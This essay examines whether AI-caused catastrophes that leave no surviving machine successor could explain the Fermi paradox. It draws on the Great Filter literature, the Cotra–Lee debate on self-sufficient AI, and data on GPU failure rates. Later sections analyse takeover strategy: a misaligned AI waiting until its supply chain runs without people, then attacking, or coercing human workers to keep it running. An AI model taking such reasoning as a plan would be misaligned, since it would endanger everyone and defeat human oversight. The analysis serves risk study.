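# AI-Triggered Catastrophes That Leave No Surviving AI Successor

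## Why an AI takeover alone does not explain an empty sky

The Fermi question, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, is why humans see no trace of any other civilization. The observable universe has roughly a billion trillion stars. Many stars in our own galaxy are billions of years older than the Sun, and a civilization with a head start that long would have had ample time to spread from star to star. Yet everything astronomers observe, from the nearest planets to distant galaxies, appears untouched by any other civilization.

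One proposed explanation for the empty sky is that civilizations build artificial intelligence and it destroys them. But a machine able to overthrow its makers should also be able to spread through space, and then the sky would be full of machines. The explanation therefore works only for disasters in which AI destroys a civilization and no machine population survives.

### The Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson gave the puzzle its standard form in *The Great Filter* (Hanson 1998), which lists nine steps from dead matter to a colonized universe. The first seven are the right kind of star system, a molecule that can copy itself, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular bodies, and tool-using animals with big brains. Humanity is now at the eighth step, and the ninth is an "explosion" of colonization outward from the home planet. Biologists had a plausible story for each of the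 early steps, and technological optimists had one for the last. Together, these stories predict a crowded sky, but the sky looks empty, so at least one of them must be wrong. The Great Filter is whatever makes it extremely unlikely that a lifeless planet will produce a civilization that visibly spreads through space. Hanson (2021), in *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news*, kept visibility in the definition, placing the filter between dead matter and a civilization that is big and visible on astronomical scales.

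If a billion trillion stars have produced no visible civilization, the filter must be strong enough that the chance per star is not much better than one in 10^21. Hanson sketched how eleven hard steps, each with odds of about one in a hundred, could combine to give odds of one in 10^22. Humanity's prospects depend on how much of the filter is behind us. If the hard part was the origin of life or of complex cells, humans are a rare success with an open future, but if it is still to come, nearly every civilization that reaches our level fails soon afterwards. Hanson thought that most of the filter was probably in biological evolution.

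Katja Grace reached a gloomier answer in *SIA doomsday* (2010). She applied the self-indication assumption, a contested rule of reasoning that treats a person's own existence as evidence for worlds with more observers. Her example has three worlds that start out equally likely and differ only in where the filter sits. In the world where the filter comes after humanity's current stage, technological but still earthbound, there are three times as many civilizations at that stage as in either of the others. The assumption therefore shifts the odds to 1:1:3, making a filter still ahead the most likely.

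Anyone who accepts that a Great Filter lies ahead of us needs a candidate for it, and AI is an obvious one. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) proposes AI as the filter.

### The visibility objection

Misaligned AI, called "unfriendly AI" or UFAI in older writing, pursues goals its makers did not intend and would reject. In a takeover, such an AI seizes control of the world from its makers. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field.

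The visibility objection is the argument that an AI which replaces its makers and expands cannot be the Great Filter, because we would see it. Spelled out, it runs:

1. If AI takeover is the Great Filter, it has befallen a great many civilizations.
2. An AI that takes over outlives its makers as a successor, meaning a machine population that can maintain, reproduce and expand itself.
3. At least a modest share of these successors do expand through space.
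4. An expanding successor is visible from far away, or else it arrives.
5. Astronomers see no such expansion, and none has arrived here.
6. Therefore AI takeover is not the Great Filter.

Grace seems to have been the first to make the point, in a November 2010 blog post titled *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters*. (A light cone here is the region of space and time that a signal moving at the speed of light can reach.) Together, her two posts from that year have an uncomfortable implication. If the filter is probably ahead of us and an expanding AI is not the filter, then some other filter is probably ahead of us.

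Hanson made the same point in passing. In a post about how much of the filter might remain, he told readers to take seriously the chance of a disaster that would destroy humanity's ability or inclination to make visible use of resources in space. He added in brackets that this disaster could not be an unfriendly super-AI, "because that should be visible." Gregory Lewis expanded this remark into a post, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, published on the forum LessWrong in 2012 and republished on his own site as *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015). He credited Grace with the fuller treatment.

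Lewis added that believing the filter lies ahead is in tension with believing AI is the main danger. The more confident someone is that the filter lies ahead, the less of the danger they should assign to an expanding AI, because the many civilizations that fail at our stage evidently do not leave expanding AIs behind. Someone who is confident that AI is the main danger should conclude that few civilizations get this far. The objection is therefore compatible with AI being very dangerous. In Lewis's own example, a planet has one chance in a googol (10^100) of producing intelligent life, which then has only one chance in ten of surviving the arrival of superintelligence. AI would kill nine civilizations in ten and still explain almost none of the sky's emptiness. Lewis nonetheless thought that the silence should lower the share of existential risk that people attribute to AI, but this follows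 only for those who put real weight on a late filter.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known advocate of the view that misaligned AI could kill everyone, replied under the post that nobody in his circle had ever thought otherwise. He wrote that unfriendly AI "exacerbates, and certainly does not explain" the puzzle. A civilization that dies would otherwise drop out of the count of possible colonizers, but if it has built AI, it may still send something out after its death. Another reader suggested that if a late filter is not AI, it must be some unidentified and likelier danger. Yudkowsky did not accept the premise that there is a late filter. He suspected, and said he hoped, that "a hidden rarity factor" keeps civilizations like ours from arising in the first place.

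Another comment in the thread gives a reason to take that seriously. Nobody knows how hard the early steps are, so it would not be very surprising to learn that fewer than one planet in 10^100 evolves intelligence, but it would be astonishing to learn that fewer than one civilization in 10^100 avoids destroying itself. An empty sky is therefore mostly evidence for hard early steps, unless one accepts the self-indication assumption. *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*, a very short LessWrong post from 2014, argues that a developed AI could easily colonize the universe, so the filter must come before anyone can build one.

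Lewis's commenters objected most to the claim that an expanding AI would be visible. Suppose the machines travel at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light. After crossing 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the galaxy, they would arrive only about a hundred years behind the first light from their launch. A young civilization would almost always see an empty sky until the machines destroyed it. The best reply was that if such expansion were common, it would have taken over most habitable planets early on, so most civilizations that ever saw an empty sky would have lived long ago. Humans, however, appeared after older stars had had billions of years to produce a colonizer. The commenter who proposed fast expansion granted that this was worrying, though he also wondered whether humans really are late. His proposal seems to replace one improbability, the empty sky, with another, our late appearance.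 The objection to an AI takeover as an explanation for the empty sky remains a strong probabilistic argument, though not a proof.

The claim that successors expand is stronger than it may look, because only a few of them need to do so. Hanson's general argument for colonization was that a niche fills up even if nearly everyone ignores it, since the few who try end up outnumbering the rest. He listed machine intelligences among the likely colonists, in the form of self-reproducing probes weighing less than a kilogram, which he thought possible within a few centuries.

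### What a no-successor catastrophe requires

The remaining weak point is premise 2, that the AI outlives its makers. A no-successor catastrophe is an AI-caused disaster that ends a civilization and leaves no surviving AI to succeed it. If this is what usually happens, AI could destroy any number of civilizations and the sky would still look empty. An AI that survives but stays at home is a different case, because a successor exists and its failure to travel still needs an explanation.

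Three conditions have to hold together. The civilization ends, no machine population can sustain itself, and nobody recovers.

Hanson's 1998 paper sets two deadlines for a disaster that could explain an empty sky, although he was writing about nuclear war and ecological disaster and barely mentioned AI as a threat. He noted that a devastating war would have to come before people dispersed across the solar system, unless it could destroy the Sun, because a single surviving colony would undermine the explanation. An ecological collapse would have to come before a civilization could "transcend" its biological inheritance, for instance through machine intelligence. This second deadline also applies to a disaster that AI causes. The collapse has to happen before there is self-sufficient AI, meaning AI and robots that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely if every human died. A data centre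 that runs for a week after the last engineer dies does not count as a successor, but a small automated industry that can mine, smelt and build its own replacements does.

For a collapse to count as a filter, Hanson required it to be much more severe than Easter Island's, leaving nothing to "rise from the ashes and try again." Centauri Dreams' *The 'Great Filter' Tackles Fermi* (2008) recounts how the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same point with the fall of Rome. Europe took about a thousand years to get from the sack of the city in 410 to the Renaissance, a negligible delay for a civilization that might last millions of years. Even a disaster that killed 99 per cent of a population and set the rest back ten thousand years would not help answer the Fermi question if the descendants later reached the stars.

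The conditions also have to hold almost every time, because a single civilization that gets through can fill a galaxy. Hanson thought it possible but unlikely that only one world in a million at our stage avoids war or ecological ruin. Even that, he pointed out, would account for only six of the filter's twenty-one factors of ten. A late catastrophe can therefore explain part of the filter alongside hard early steps.

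### The four routes in order of time

AI could end a civilization without leaving a surviving AI successor in four broad ways. It could cause a war or use weapons of mass destruction. Civilization could collapse, or an AI could attack it, before machines can sustain themselves. Rival AIs could destroy one another and everything else. Or an AI could take over and later destroy itself.

*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, by Turchin and Denkenberger, is the most useful guide for placing these catastrophes. It sorts several dozen scenarios, each ending in human extinction or the end of civilization, by how powerful the AI is and whose agency causes the disaster. Turchin and Denkenberger expect AI power to grow steadily, so they also use it as a rough indicator of when each scenario could occur. The responsible agent may be a human who blunders,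 wants mass death, or accepts a small risk of catastrophe for private gain. It may also be the AI, through a bug or its goals, or several agents in something like an arms race. In some scenarios nobody intends anything, as when a purely advisory system predicts an outcome that looks good but is bad.

Turchin and Denkenberger classify AI by power as narrow, young or mature. Narrow AI, such as game-playing programs and autonomous drones, can be superhuman at particular tasks but does not improve itself. Young AI is more capable than most humans and has begun improving itself, but it is not yet superintelligent. It works under time pressure because its owners may switch it off and rival systems may overtake it. Mature AI has already taken over the Earth and may spread through the galaxy. Turchin and Denkenberger expected the danger to peak between the first self-improving AI and the point when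 one AI, or a group of them, gains global power. They took their dates from a 2017 survey that gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. Those dates are old, but the order of the stages does not depend on them.

The two researchers were not writing about the Fermi question and did not sort their scenarios by whether any machines survive. Their best-known entry, the paperclip maximizer, is a mature AI that pursues its goal of turning all available matter into paperclips, and it would be highly visible. Their stages still show where each route is likely to encounter problems when we consider survival.

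War and weapons of mass destruction come first because narrow AI is enough to trigger a catastrophe of this kind. Turchin and Denkenberger list a failure in an automated nuclear deterrent and the use of AI in dangerous biotechnology among the risks of this stage. Narrow AI depends on people to keep it running, so there is little chance that it would outlast them as a successor. It is harder to explain how the catastrophe would kill everyone, or at least prevent the survivors from ever rebuilding.

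A collapse or attack before machines are self-sufficient overlaps with this and extends into the young stage. It could start with narrow malicious software that shuts down power, transport and food production worldwide. Later, an AI with its own aims could attack while it still needs human power stations. Turchin and Denkenberger thought that an escaped AI would more naturally hide first and acquire robots and other resources, so an early attack requires an AI that is reckless, mistaken or cornered.

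War between rival AIs would come at the end of the young stage and the beginning of the mature one. An AI that has escaped its owners may face a copy of itself that the owners have sent after it, or an AI from another laboratory. By then the rivals may well control factories and robots, and the fighting would have to destroy all of these on every side to leave no surviving AI.

The last possibility is self-destruction, which Turchin and Denkenberger call "AI halting". A mature AI stops working because of a technical fault or a philosophical problem with its own goals. They rated late halting a low-probability event. It could also explain an empty sky only if it happened before the AI spread beyond its makers' star system, because an AI that had already rebuilt a few thousand star systems would have left something for astronomers to find.

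## What AI would need to keep running without people

For a catastrophe to leave no surviving AI successor, it has to happen before AI systems can keep running without people. Today every AI system depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. Greater intelligence alone would not end this dependence, because an AI in a data centre cannot replace a broken pump without machinery to do the physical work.

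The term "self-sufficient AI" comes from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. In *Self-sufficient AI*, a January post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) offered it as a more concrete milestone than "artificial general intelligence", whose meaning people already disputed. Her test is whether the AIs could "keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" without people. It covers the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry.

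Running indefinitely is a demanding standard. At first, the AIs could multiply by making their software more compact, so that more copies fit on the same machines. Once they could compact it no further, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new buildings and power stations. Later they would need substitutes for whatever ran short and protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

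The milestone also depends on how much work people have handed over to AI. An AI might be able to run a power station, but if human crews still do the work and all die on the same day, there may be no robots on site to take over. Cotra doubted that the gap between what AI can do and what it is used for would last more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chip makers would race to automate. She thought self-sufficient AI was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. On that forecast, a plague that killed everyone in early 2036 would probably leave machines that could keep running for centuries.

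In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra used "adequacy" to mean the first point at which machines can produce anything at all in a sector without people. No major sector has reached it. Tractors and combine harvesters greatly increase what a farmer can grow, but without farmers they would harvest nothing. To keep running on a planet without people, AI would need adequacy in AI production, which includes the whole chain from mines and power stations to finished chips. Output could fall by 99% and AI could still keep running, provided the machines built replacements faster than the old equipment failed.

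### The debate between Cotra and Lee

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about self-driving cars and delivery robots, thinks Cotra's dates are much too early. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra in the magazine *Asterisk*, he put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20% chance that self-sufficient AI never arrives.

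Robots account for much of the gap. Cotra pointed out that manufacturers already produce humanoid robots in the thousands or tens of thousands, and she suspected that poor "brains" rather than poor bodies kept them from being useful. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robots useful. Lee thought the bodies also fell short, above all the hands, because picking something up without crushing it takes fine control and many touch sensors. Collier cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack even the sensors to record how human touch works. She also gave the usual reply, that robots could compensate with other sensors, as self-driving cars supplement cameras with lidar and radar.

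Lee was at least as worried about upkeep. A human body can work for decades, whereas a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. Six years earlier, he had written that Starship's sidewalk robots, which delivered lunches at George Mason University, seemed about to appear everywhere. The robots worked, and he could think of no major breakthrough they still needed, but they are still not everywhere. He expected that even after someone builds a humanoid with all the necessary abilities, it would take another 10 to 20 years to make a hundred million or a billion cheap, repairable ones.

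Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate a yearly doubling in production once everyone agreed that the robot bodies were good enough. Lee accepted that manufacturing costs follow predictable curves but said that reliability does not. Ten years ago, the driverless-taxi company Waymo had software that handled 99% of cases correctly, but it was very hard to predict how long the remaining 1% would take.

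They also disagreed about how many people would be needed for the tasks robots could not do. Both could imagine an AI directing human workers through cameras and earpieces well before robots could do everything. Cotra thought that a few thousand people might be enough to support millions of robots. Lee thought it would take far more, because the remaining tasks are scattered across the world. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the 1% of the work that the robot cannot.

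Tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers never write down, is another obstacle. Lee thought that if every employee of the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this know-how because it is valuable, and that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

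Her first answer assumes that the training would be profitable. Lee was unsure, because machines probably already do most of the routine work in chip factories, and replacing the people who fix them would save salaries but might not make the factories run faster. Cotra replied that the profit would come from building more factories. AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, and Collier noted that a shortage of trained people holds back expansion in America. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but wondered whether the experts' unwritten knowledge was the real bottleneck.

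Collier then asked about the many upstream components that nobody has much incentive to automate. Cotra expected general-purpose robots to take on these tasks together, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. Her ten-year forecast depends heavily on this answer, because profit can give companies a reason to automate a chip factory, but AI running without people would also need the unprofitable work that keeps the factory supplied.

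AI might be able to keep running without people or humanoid robots. Cotra suggested that superintelligent systems could direct laboratory research that produced tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee did not rule this out, but he thought it might take decades. He said that aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but nobody is close to building a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. Machines that heal the way a cut finger does could be just as far off.

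Both described evidence that would change their minds. Cotra would track the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoid robots made and the progress of general-purpose robot software. If that software stagnated over the next couple of years, she would push back her forecast for the robot route. She would also like a map of the whole AI production chain showing how many people it still needs. She guessed that it needs tens of millions today, and Lee agreed.

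Lee would watch the number, cost and repairability of humanoid robots in particular. Specialised robots work well alongside a person who brings them parts and repairs them, so specialised robots alone could automate 99% of a job and still leave the person essential. A rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest that he was wrong.

### Robots in 2026

The number of humanoid robots is rising quickly from a very low base. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They distrusted the trend because most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* gave a slightly higher count for 2025 and a forecast of 62,500 Chinese shipments in 2026.

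Industrial customers are starting to order humanoid robots. According to Reuters' *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants* (2026), the British company Humanoid plans to put 1,000 to 2,000 robots into the German supplier Schaeffler's factories by 2032, starting with box handling. The logistics company GXO may take up to 1,000 humanoids over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Tesla has begun producing its Optimus robot, and Elon Musk said customer shipments could start in 2027 (Owens, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, 2026).

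The work humanoid robots do is still modest. City News Service described about a dozen humanoids loading parts at a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, with a success rate above 98%. They needed some 15,000 practice grasps to reach that rate, and they take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part that a skilled worker loads in about 15. In a year they handled just over 60,000 parts, which one skilled worker could load in 250 hours, or about six weeks. According to the article, humanoids will probably be unable to do welding, painting and wiring in car production for at least another eight years.

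Robots have more difficulty in unfamiliar surroundings. The Californian company Figure says that its robots completed 56% of trials of tasks such as folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were new to them. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, noted that a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed only 9%. Such a large gain from training data supports Cotra's view that software has been the weaker part. Even so, robots that fail nearly half of their trials at household tasks are not ready to repair a substation.

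Production could grow enormously if the robots became useful. Denain and Rivière judged that if demand surged suddenly at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. At a steady ten million a year, it would take another decade to reach the lower of Lee's two figures. Factories on that scale would need roughly 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them, so the robot industry would depend on human labour until robots could do those jobs.

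### What would stop, and what would restart it

Nobody has ever left an industrial economy running without people, so any timetable for its failure is a rough guess based on how each part normally works.

**Electricity** would probably fail within days, though guesses for a whole grid range from a few days to about two weeks, and an isolated hydroelectric dam might run for longer. Gas-fired stations rely on pipelines that people operate, coal-fired ones need a constant feed from the stockpile, and nuclear reactors shut themselves down when something goes wrong. Supply has to match demand at every moment, so when enough stations drop out, the others shut down too. Engineers restart a dead grid with a "black start", in which a generator that needs no outside power starts a bigger station and crews reconnect the network piece by piece. An AI could send the switching commands, but it would need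 robots and spares to replace burnt-out equipment.

**Cooling** depends on the same power. A data centre that loses grid power falls back on diesel generators, typically with enough fuel for a day or two. When the pumps and fans stop, chips at full load overheat within minutes and protective circuits switch them off, so a cooling failure usually stops the machines without destroying them. Restarting the cooling takes power, coolant, and someone to change clogged filters and worn pumps. An AI with more chips than it needed could make cooling much easier by running a few of them slowly in a cold place.

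**Spare parts** would be a problem even if power and cooling kept working. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training a large language model, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. The training ran on 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems accounted for about 78% of the interruptions.

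Software can work around some hardware failures. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes automation that finds faulty servers and removes them from a job on about 32,000 GPUs, but the servers still need repair. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,168 GPUs over 855 days and reports many faults that staff had to clear with a reset or a reboot. One memory error lasted 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month, and many of those failures needed repair by the vendor. Without people, a large data centre would therefore lose capacity from the first day, though it might keep running at reduced capacity for years if robots could salvage parts from failed machines.

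**Chip factories** would stop within hours of losing power and would be the hardest to bring back. They need filtered air, ultrapure water and a constant supply of gases and chemicals, and a sudden stop can ruin the wafers in progress. The research group AI Impacts pointed out that each step in making advanced chips has only a few key suppliers, in different parts of the world. Restarting a factory would therefore mean restarting its suppliers too. Engineers also learn much of what they know through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found this knowledge difficult to copy.

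**Mines** would produce almost nothing without their crews, and underground ones would begin to flood when the pumps stopped. But the buildings, cars and cables of an empty city hold more refined steel, copper and aluminium than a small machine population could use for a very long time, so reopening most mines would not be urgent. The robots would have to reopen particular mines for specialised materials such as semiconductor-grade quartz.

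**Transport** that relies on human drivers would stop at once, and self-driving vehicles would stop when they ran out of charge or fuel. Stored petrol goes stale within months and diesel lasts somewhat longer, so electric vehicles charged by local solar panels seem easiest to restart. They could carry goods between sites on one continent, but today's chip industry also needs ports, cranes and ships.

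**Robots** have to carry out all of these restarts, and they may break down sooner than what they are repairing. Lee's imagined prototype lasts only days between repairs. Robots that can repair one another can keep working until the parts run out, but making new parts takes factories, which need power and chips.

### Closure

Closure is the share of its own parts that a machine economy can make. Like Hanson's self-reproducing probes, an economy with full closure would need only energy and raw materials.

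Even with very high closure, robots can be unable to keep replacing themselves. Suppose they can make every part of a new robot except one. If each robot needs *k* of that part and there are *S* in storage, they can build at most *S*/*k* more robots.

Denain and Rivière's figures suggest that the missing part could realistically be a reducer, a gearbox that lowers a motor's speed to give it enough torque to move a heavy limb. Their reference humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about three million of those a year. If a full year's output were in storage, it would be enough for 500,000 robots. A population that began with 1,000 robots and doubled every year would use up that stock in about nine years. A stock ten times larger would last only three or four years more, because each doubling uses about as many parts as all the earlier doublings combined. Once the parts were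 gone, the population would shrink as its robots wore out.

Most other parts would be plentiful, since the world makes about seven billion cameras and tens of billions of bearings a year. But a machine economy that lacked only one type of part in a thousand, a closure of 99.9%, would still run down.

Reducers are among the easier missing parts to make, because they require micrometre tolerances and no clean room. Chips require nanometre precision and clean rooms, so the last missing part is more likely to be a chip, or a lens or chemical essential to making chips.

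The machines could also change the design to eliminate the part, or accept a worse substitute. Lee granted that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks, perhaps if the world's machines were refitted with bigger knobs. Denain and Rivière noted that the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision work with simple grippers. A machine economy could therefore reach full closure with much cruder products than today's.

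An AI would find it hard to know in advance that its supply chain could run entirely without people. AI Impacts argued that it would have to test every step of the chain in practice before relying on it. General skill with robot hands would not be enough. Most people can use their hands well but have never learned to make a chip.

### How fast the chips would wear out

Until the machines can make new chips, they have to live on a shrinking stock. If a fraction *r* fails every year and nothing replaces the losses, a starting stock *N*₀ falls after *t* years to

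*N*(*t*) = *N*₀(1 − *r*)^*t*

Of ten million accelerators, the GPUs and similar chips that run AI, about 770,000 would still work after 50 years if 5% failed each year, and about 52,000 if 10% did. The number of working chips would halve every 13.5 years at 5% and every 6.6 years at 10%. Only one would be left after about 310 years at 5%, or about 150 years at 10%.

Published GPU failure rates vary widely, partly because they count different things. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* calculates a rate of about 9% a year from the 148 GPU faults and 72 memory faults in Meta's training run. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* uses all 419 interruptions in that run, including software bugs and network faults, and gets one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 16% a year.

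Many of these interruptions do not permanently damage a chip. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and a smaller study of 256 GPUs in which it resolved 73%. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) is closer to the situation of an AI that depends on leftover hardware. Its operators tested and sorted 128 second-hand V100s, an older Nvidia GPU, then ran them for a year. Only 8 of the 58 incidents required replacing a device, and only one of those devices was a GPU. The operators put the failure rate for all devices at about 6.25% a year. One replaced GPU is too little evidence to estimate a separate rate for GPUs, but the replacements suggest that processors and network cards might fail first.

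The best long record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran for nearly seven years. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years and found that reliability depended strongly on how well heat escaped. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* gives six-year survival rates for GPUs in the bottom cage of each cabinet, where the cold air came in. They were more than 90% in the cage's lowest positions and more than 60% in its highest. *SSH-Net* (2026), a later analysis of Titan, also found lower survival in the top cage than in the bottom one. Titan had 18,688 GPUs at a time, but its records cover more than 30,000, presumably because staff replaced so many.

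If each rate stayed constant, ten million chips would dwindle as follows:

| Evidence | Approximate loss per year | Left after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Titan, lowest positions in the bottom cage | 1.7% | 4.2 million |
| Second-hand V100 cluster, all devices | 6.25% | 400,000 |
| Titan, highest positions in the bottom cage | 8% | 140,000 |
| Meta, GPU and memory faults | 9% | 90,000 |
| Meta, interruptions of every kind | 16% | 1,600 |

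Some estimates of chip life are much lower. AI Impacts gave GPUs five to seven years, and Tom's Hardware reported an unnamed Google architect's view that heavily used ones last three years at most. Goedecke traced the three-year claim to a pseudonymous tweet, which apparently quoted a paid interview. He contrasted the claim with Google's statement that some of its own AI chips were still running at full utilization after eight years.

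A loss of 5 to 10% a year therefore seems reasonable for heavily used chips, but is probably too high for chips that an AI kept cool and ran gently. Extrapolating to 50 years is much less certain, because the records cover less than a decade and failures could accelerate as solder joints and other components age. Even so, the chips would probably last for decades, whereas the grid might fail within two weeks.

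### Living on scavenged chips

A small AI population might use those decades to rebuild. Suppose everyone dies at once and leaves behind one AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip with a solar panel and controls two robots. The AI can copy itself whenever the robots find another chip and panel, and the robots can build more robots from salvaged parts. Ordinary houses contain usable chips, and data centres contain far more. Solar panels can work for 25 to 30 years or longer. The population could grow for decades on salvaged hardware while it worked out how to make chips.

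Advocates of this view add that the machines would not have to rebuild today's chip industry. Human manufacturers chose their methods to make huge numbers of chips cheaply. The most advanced factories print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, using extraordinarily complex equipment. Electron-beam lithography, which draws the patterns with a beam of electrons, can produce very fine detail with much simpler equipment but is far too slow for mass production. An AI with no competitors could fill warehouses with these slow machines. It might even learn to grow computing devices from biological material, since brains show that this is physically possible.

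This AI could keep running after the grid fails because it has its own solar panels. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but a resourceful electrical engineer could rewire one to work without it, using car batteries and other common parts.

Reliability is a more serious problem. A robot made from scrap is likely to be clumsier than the robots that built it, and building it adds to their wear. The population grows only if the robots build, on average, more than one working replacement for each robot that breaks down for good. If every generation is worse than the last, growth soon stops. A small population is also more vulnerable, since an accident could destroy two robots but probably not a thousand, even if they were all in one factory. Computing power matters too. If the chips from a self-driving car can control a robot, there are plenty to salvage, but if each robot needs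 thousands of accelerators, the supply could run out before new chips are available.

Turchin set a much higher requirement in the post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. He argued that an AI that wants to rule a world without humans needs robotic infrastructure that can run without them, and he named chip factories as the main difficulty. In his scenario, the AI secretly takes over one country, where robots build more robots for about a year. Their economy has to grow to a size comparable to the whole world's. But this AI has to defeat other countries and survive their retaliation, whereas an AI scavenging on an empty planet would have no enemies and could start much smaller. Turchin also recognised that an AI without robots could kill everybody and itself.

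The scavenging argument does not apply to every AI. A narrow system that helped start a war could not search for chips afterwards. Cotra thought even current AI agents, left to do AI research without people, would probably get stuck within weeks, and repairing robots in a ruined city would be harder still. The argument is hard to dismiss for an AI that could deliberately overthrow its makers, because such an AI would be much more capable.

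If that is right, an AI needs only enough power, working chips and robots when its makers die to become self-sufficient before that equipment wears out. The period in which a catastrophe could leave no AI successor might then end years or decades before the dates that Cotra and Lee gave, unless the disaster also destroyed most of the hardware, as a nuclear war might. Even a thousand-year wait for the first new chip factory would be as negligible as Europe's delay after the fall of Rome.

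## Collapse or attack before AI is self-sufficient

AI may be able to cause a global catastrophe well before it could survive one. The share of civilizations that end during this period depends on how long the period lasts and how dangerous each year of it is.

The danger of each year is the hazard rate, *h*: the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose that *h* is constant and the window lasts *T* years. Divide the window into *n* short, equal steps. The chance of catastrophe in one step is about *hT*/*n*, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *hT*/*n*)^*n*. As the steps become shorter, this approaches exp(−*hT*), where exp is the exponential function. The chance of a catastrophe within *T* years is therefore

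*P* = 1 − exp(−*hT*)

At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, a 20-year window gives 1 − exp(−0.02), or about 2%. For 99.9% of civilizations to fail within 20 years, exp(−20*h*) has to equal 0.001, so *h* is ln(1000)/20, or about 35% a year. (At such high rates, compounding within the year matters. A civilization that is intact on the first day of a year has about a 29% chance of failing before the last.)

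| Length of window | Share that fail at 0.1% a year | Share that fail at 1% a year | Rate at which 99.9% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1% | 10% | 69% a year |
| 20 years | 2% | 18% | 35% a year |
| 50 years | 5% | 39% | 14% a year |
| 200 years | 18% | 86% | 3.5% a year |

If AI is already dangerous enough to cause such a catastrophe, the period before it becomes self-sufficient would last about ten years on Cotra's forecast and about fifty on Lee's. It would be shorter if AI could run on scavenged chips while it rebuilt. At a risk of 1% a year, most civilizations would survive this period on either forecast. The risk would have to be much higher than that nearly everywhere to explain why we see no sign of alien civilizations.

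### Why an AI would have reason to wait

Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. AI Impacts replied that both sides in a conflict can lose. If everybody died tomorrow, the AI would lose the people who run its power stations and make its chips, and it would probably fail soon after. An AI with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them, so it has a strong reason to leave people alone until it has tested a replacement for them at every step of its supply chain.

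The tests would also warn people. Telling whether a superintelligent AI is lying about its goals may be extremely hard, but AI Impacts thought it would be much easier to notice an AI manufacturing semiconductors or maintaining its own electricity grid. People might ask for such a test themselves, for example by telling an AI to design self-reproducing space probes, which AI Impacts called an obviously dangerous request.

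An AI might instead keep the skilled workers alive and force or persuade them to go on working. If it succeeds, it becomes a successor. In *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI is short for transformative AI), AI Impacts considered keeping the workers on harder than winning over a small, hand-picked group, because the workers are spread across the world and the AI would need all of the relevant ones. Turchin and Denkenberger thought a few enslaved people might be enough to build the infrastructure an AI needed. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the AI Impacts post expected that, for an ambitious AI, keeping some humans around would take the fewest resources, possibly for generations.

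Other readers thought the argument underestimated the AI. One said that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would probably have secured its independence already, since anything that plans so well is unlikely to overlook its electricity supply. Another complained that the post never tried to solve the problem from the AI's position. An AI would need only good reason to believe that it could build a working chip factory before its chips ran out. Its power stations could also run longer between fuel deliveries if only data centres used the electricity.

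These replies imply a shorter wait, but a capable AI with long-term goals would still do better to attack only once it could survive alone. That attack would leave a successor, so a catastrophe that leaves none requires an AI that attacks before then.

### Why an AI might attack early anyway

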